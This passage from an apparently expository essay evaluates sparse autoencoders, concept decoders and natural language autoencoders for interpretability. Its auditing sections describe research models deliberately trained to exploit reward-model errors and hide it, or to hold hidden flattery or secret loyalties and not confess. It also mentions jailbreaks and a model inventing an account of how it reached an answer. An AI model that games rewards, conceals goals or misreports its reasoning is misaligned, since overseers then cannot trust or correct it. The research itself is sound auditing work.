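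To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They tested whether this practitioner does better when SAE classifiers are among the options. They scored performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

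With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the conditions harder:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They changed the kind of text between training and testing, for instance by translating it.

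In the first three conditions, SAE classifiers gave no meaningful average improvement. (With wrong labels, validation data can't be used to identify the best method, so the researchers compared one SAE classifier with logistic regression.) On the eight datasets with changed text, the SAE classifier often did worse than logistic regression. In one, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Its label was right for the texts that activate it, but someone who relied on that label would have made wrong predictions about French.

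Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs, using classifiers that took each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary classifiers a comparable way to combine information across tokens. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper mentions 60 for this comparison, so the exact figures are less useful than the drop under the fairer baseline.

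The paper also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better on these tasks, but the trend was not statistically significant. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks researchers care about.

### Harmful intent on unfamiliar data

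In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed test of a single concept, whether a user's request to a Gemma 2 chat model is harmful. Some requests contained a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to help with something it would normally refuse. The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful requests on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some of the test requests only looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters.

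An ordinary linear classifier on the raw activations had an AUC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers with a single latent could not fit the training data. Those with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected classifiers that used a few meaningful latents to generalize better, because they would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

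They also trained linear classifiers on the SAE's reconstructions, which combine all the latents. The AUC was lower than with the raw activations, by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. So the reconstructions had lost some information relevant to harmful intent, and a test on familiar requests would barely have shown the loss.

Smith and colleagues said they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing these results and negative findings from other groups. Their colleague Nanda (2025) later described a wider change in the team's approach in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now judges its methods on measurable safety-related tasks instead of aiming for a complete account of a model.

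In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Sam Marks of Anthropic objected that the experiments don't test whether SAEs find the right concepts. Even a perfect decomposition might not yield better classifiers, because a rule that uses few concepts won't necessarily work better on new data. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Another participant pointed out that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the dataset's definition. In that case, the SAE should learn the model's version, and researchers should test whether that version predicts the model's behavior, such as a refusal.

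That suggestion comes closer to predictive value, and I think Marks's objection is correct but limited. Neither point makes the SAE more useful to someone who needs to detect harmful requests now.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results come from detection, steering and unlearning, tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance and the SAE has to act on it. Other methods can do these tasks with labeled examples or just a prompt. A researcher who can't name the concept can't label examples or write a prompt for it, but can still filter the long list of candidates that an SAE supplies.

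The main evidence comes from a method that some of the same researchers developed for generating hypotheses about text. They train an SAE on the embeddings of news headlines, select latents that predict how many readers click, and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, direct prompting of a language model and other baselines, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

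In a second example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the next one. This suggested that the model picks the rhyme first and then writes a line that leads to it, and interventions supported that. Someone who assumed that the model picks a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line would have predicted the wrong effect from suppressing the latent.

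Peng, Movva and colleagues add that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. Once researchers have found a concept through a latent, they can label the texts for that concept directly, without using the latent. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines would therefore be a poor detector, but it could still lead researchers to a correct hypothesis.

The distinction fits the DeepMind team's experience. Their one clear success with SAEs was discovering a flaw in their own data. A latent for question marks separated harmless from harmful requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences, and the removal presumably also helped the linear classifier that later beat the SAE.

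But researchers can also make discoveries with simple methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated human text from ChatGPT's mostly by punctuation, since the AI texts more often ended in a period. They could have learned the same thing by looking at the tokens an ordinary classifier scored highest. Another latent led them to sentences that a standard grammar dataset had wrongly marked as correct. Logistic regression also found many of these, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences. The headline study is also about readers' behavior, not a model's, so it supports SAEs as tools for analyzing text more than as explanations of a network.

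### Two ways to train a readable code

An SAE learns its code first, and people find out afterwards whether it helps them predict anything. Two recent designs produce answers or descriptions in ordinary language, but they train the code on different targets:

| | Predictive Concept Decoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 16 active latents per token, out of 32,768 | A text of under 500 tokens |
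| What the code must recover | The text that follows | The activation |
| Measure of error | Log loss | Squared error |
| What a person reads | Answers to questions, and labels of latents | The text itself |

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads the first two pieces, and an encoder turns its activations on the middle piece into a sparse code. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, sees only this code and has to predict the last piece token by token:

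loss = −Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens of the last piece, code)

This is close to the information bottleneck with the text that follows as the relevant variable, except that it limits the number of active latents in the code rather than the code's information content. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user has a job. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its code has to be useful for answering many different questions.

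Huang and colleagues compared this with LatentQA, a decoder that reads the full activations. The sparse version did about as well as LatentQA on questions about two user attributes held out of training, after training on 36 million tokens. A version with an ordinary SAE as its encoder did poorly. So a code trained to predict text was much more useful to the decoder than one trained to reconstruct activations.

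On harder tests the sparse code had mixed effects:

- They asked what Llama was thinking about after it had received one of three kinds of jailbreak. For a jailbreak that hides the request in a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful topic in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for other methods. For another kind, removing the sparse code and passing on the full activations more than tripled the decoder's success.
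- They gave Llama a "top-secret" hint containing the answer to a question about a large prime number. Asked how it got the answer, Llama usually made up a clever trick. The decoder often revealed the hint, but again did best without the sparse code.
- They added a concept's direction to Llama's activations. The decoder named the concept more often than Llama or LatentQA did. But among the 16 latents closest to the added direction, an ordinary SAE's labels were directly relevant more often.

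These tests don't measure predictive value as defined above, because the decoder never receives the prompt. Some of the information it gets from the code is available to anyone who reads the prompt. To measure what the code adds, researchers would have to give the same decoder the prompt and compare its loss with and without the code.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are again trained for reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two modified copies of the language model they are studying. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and returns an activation ĥ. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖², and the verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning that rewards low error.

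Text can score well on this error without being readable or true. In early experiments, some runs produced gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalize the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Training on the summaries alone gives an explained variance of about 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

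Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. On five tasks with known answers, the explanations became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly, as on one classification task where accuracy with the Claude Opus 4.6 version rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers note that a language model with the full prompt would probably do well on all five tasks, so here too the tests don't show what the explanations add to the input.

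The method did lead to one correct prediction about the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the texts referred to Russian before that mention and well before the model answered in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response. They searched the training data and found such examples.

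### Does the text explain the activation or only identify it?

The verbalizer's texts also often contain false claims about the prompt, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several tokens are more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the texts as a source of hypotheses and check the important ones with other methods.

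Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training objective. In one of their examples, a text describes a state that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, removing the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one (say, that the model is estimating the reader's social class), would not lower the score. If the added claim does affect the reconstruction, the score depends on how close the result is to the original activation, not on whether the claim is true.

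The original paper contains some evidence against this. When the researchers deleted single claims from a text, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that these claims were all about the prompt, which anyone can check, rather than what the model was doing with it. False claims related to the prompt also helped more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness instead of truth.

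A similar doubt applies to evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model recognizes a test. The verbalizer's texts mention tests more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often when researchers make the prompts more realistic. This shows that some internal state differs between tests and real use. That state could be a belief about being tested, but it could also be a response to artificial wording or benchmark format.

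Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, and they did not test how often a false account scores as well as a true one. The case of the faulty training data also shows that these texts can help researchers find real causes. But the objection to the score is sound, and it also applies to SAEs.

Their main remedy is to derive predictions from a claim and check a sample of them against the model's behavior. For example, if the model is softening bad news, weakening that state should make its answers blunter. If it is estimating social class, the same change should affect how its answers vary with the reader's apparent income. Scoring these predictions by log loss would give credit for the part of the text that reconstruction does not measure.

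### Searching for planted behavior

Auditing studies come closest to practical use. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask an auditor to find it with or without a given tool.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an earlier study by Marks and colleagues. The model's training included invented documents about 52 errors supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model learned to exploit 47 of these errors, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI auditor had to discover that the model had learned to associate its odd habits with reward model errors. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data, either directly or through an SAE trained on it.

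With a natural language autoencoder, auditors could succeed without seeing any training data. They typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations and found a reference to reward-model biases. An SAE trained on the same kind of general text didn't reliably help in any setup. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none that connected the model's separate habits to their common cause.

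Several details limit this result. The autoencoder starts as a copy of the flawed model, so it contains knowledge from the invented documents. An autoencoder trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from a model's internals, and calibrated the grader against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the auditors found, which may be the most important detail for predictive value. It helped them name the cause, but nobody tested whether this improved their predictions for new prompts.

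Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, covered more kinds of flaw. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses, of which only one had to be right:

| Tools | Success rate |
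|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Tools that use a model's internals did help on some models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, where five such tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. These tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

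This is a fair test of only one way to use SAEs. The auditor received the strongest latents from 50 general prompts, and a loyalty that appears only in conversations about one country might not activate any relevant latents on those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that reveal good evidence on their own don't always help the auditor. The auditor may underuse the tools, fail to separate the evidence from noise, or fail to turn it into the right hypothesis.

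### Predictors, questions and wrong reasons

So the measured value of a decomposition depends on who uses it. In the reward-model study, auditors who could search only the early training data did better than those who could search all of it. Those with access to all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they seemed to expect the cause. A better auditor might not have made this mistake, and would then have gained less from a tool that corrected it. According to Marks, simply searching the training data by meaning was also a strong baseline in the original version of this audit.

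The wording of questions also affects scores. Huang and colleagues tried three phrasings for each jailbreak and kept the one that worked best for each method. In a related experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores change by up to 10% after simple rewording. Log loss averaged over ordinary prompts also hides the value of explaining rare behavior, much as explained variance hides rare concepts.

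The compute required limits how many questions people can ask. The reinforcement learning for a natural language autoencoder on the open model Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering all of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. SAEs and linear classifiers take far less compute to run.

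An explanation can also predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose the model in the first example refuses any question that contains "mg", whether or not it involves a drug dose. On medical questions the two usually coincide, so the dose explanation still improves predictions by 0.53 bits per question. On questions about food labels, it might be right only half of the time. If the model also refuses half of those questions, a predictor who still trusts the explanation at 90% has an average loss of 1.74 bits per question, which is 0.74 bits more than without the explanation.

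Huang and colleagues report two examples that show how to tell the difference. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active latents had a label that included legal contexts. The same label also covers periods and references to future events, and nobody changed the latent to see whether the refusals changed. The second example is Llama's tendency to call 9.11 larger than 9.9. The decoder often mentioned dates, and latents related to dates were active more than 90% of the time. In this case, earlier researchers had suppressed neurons related to dates, and Llama's answers became correct.
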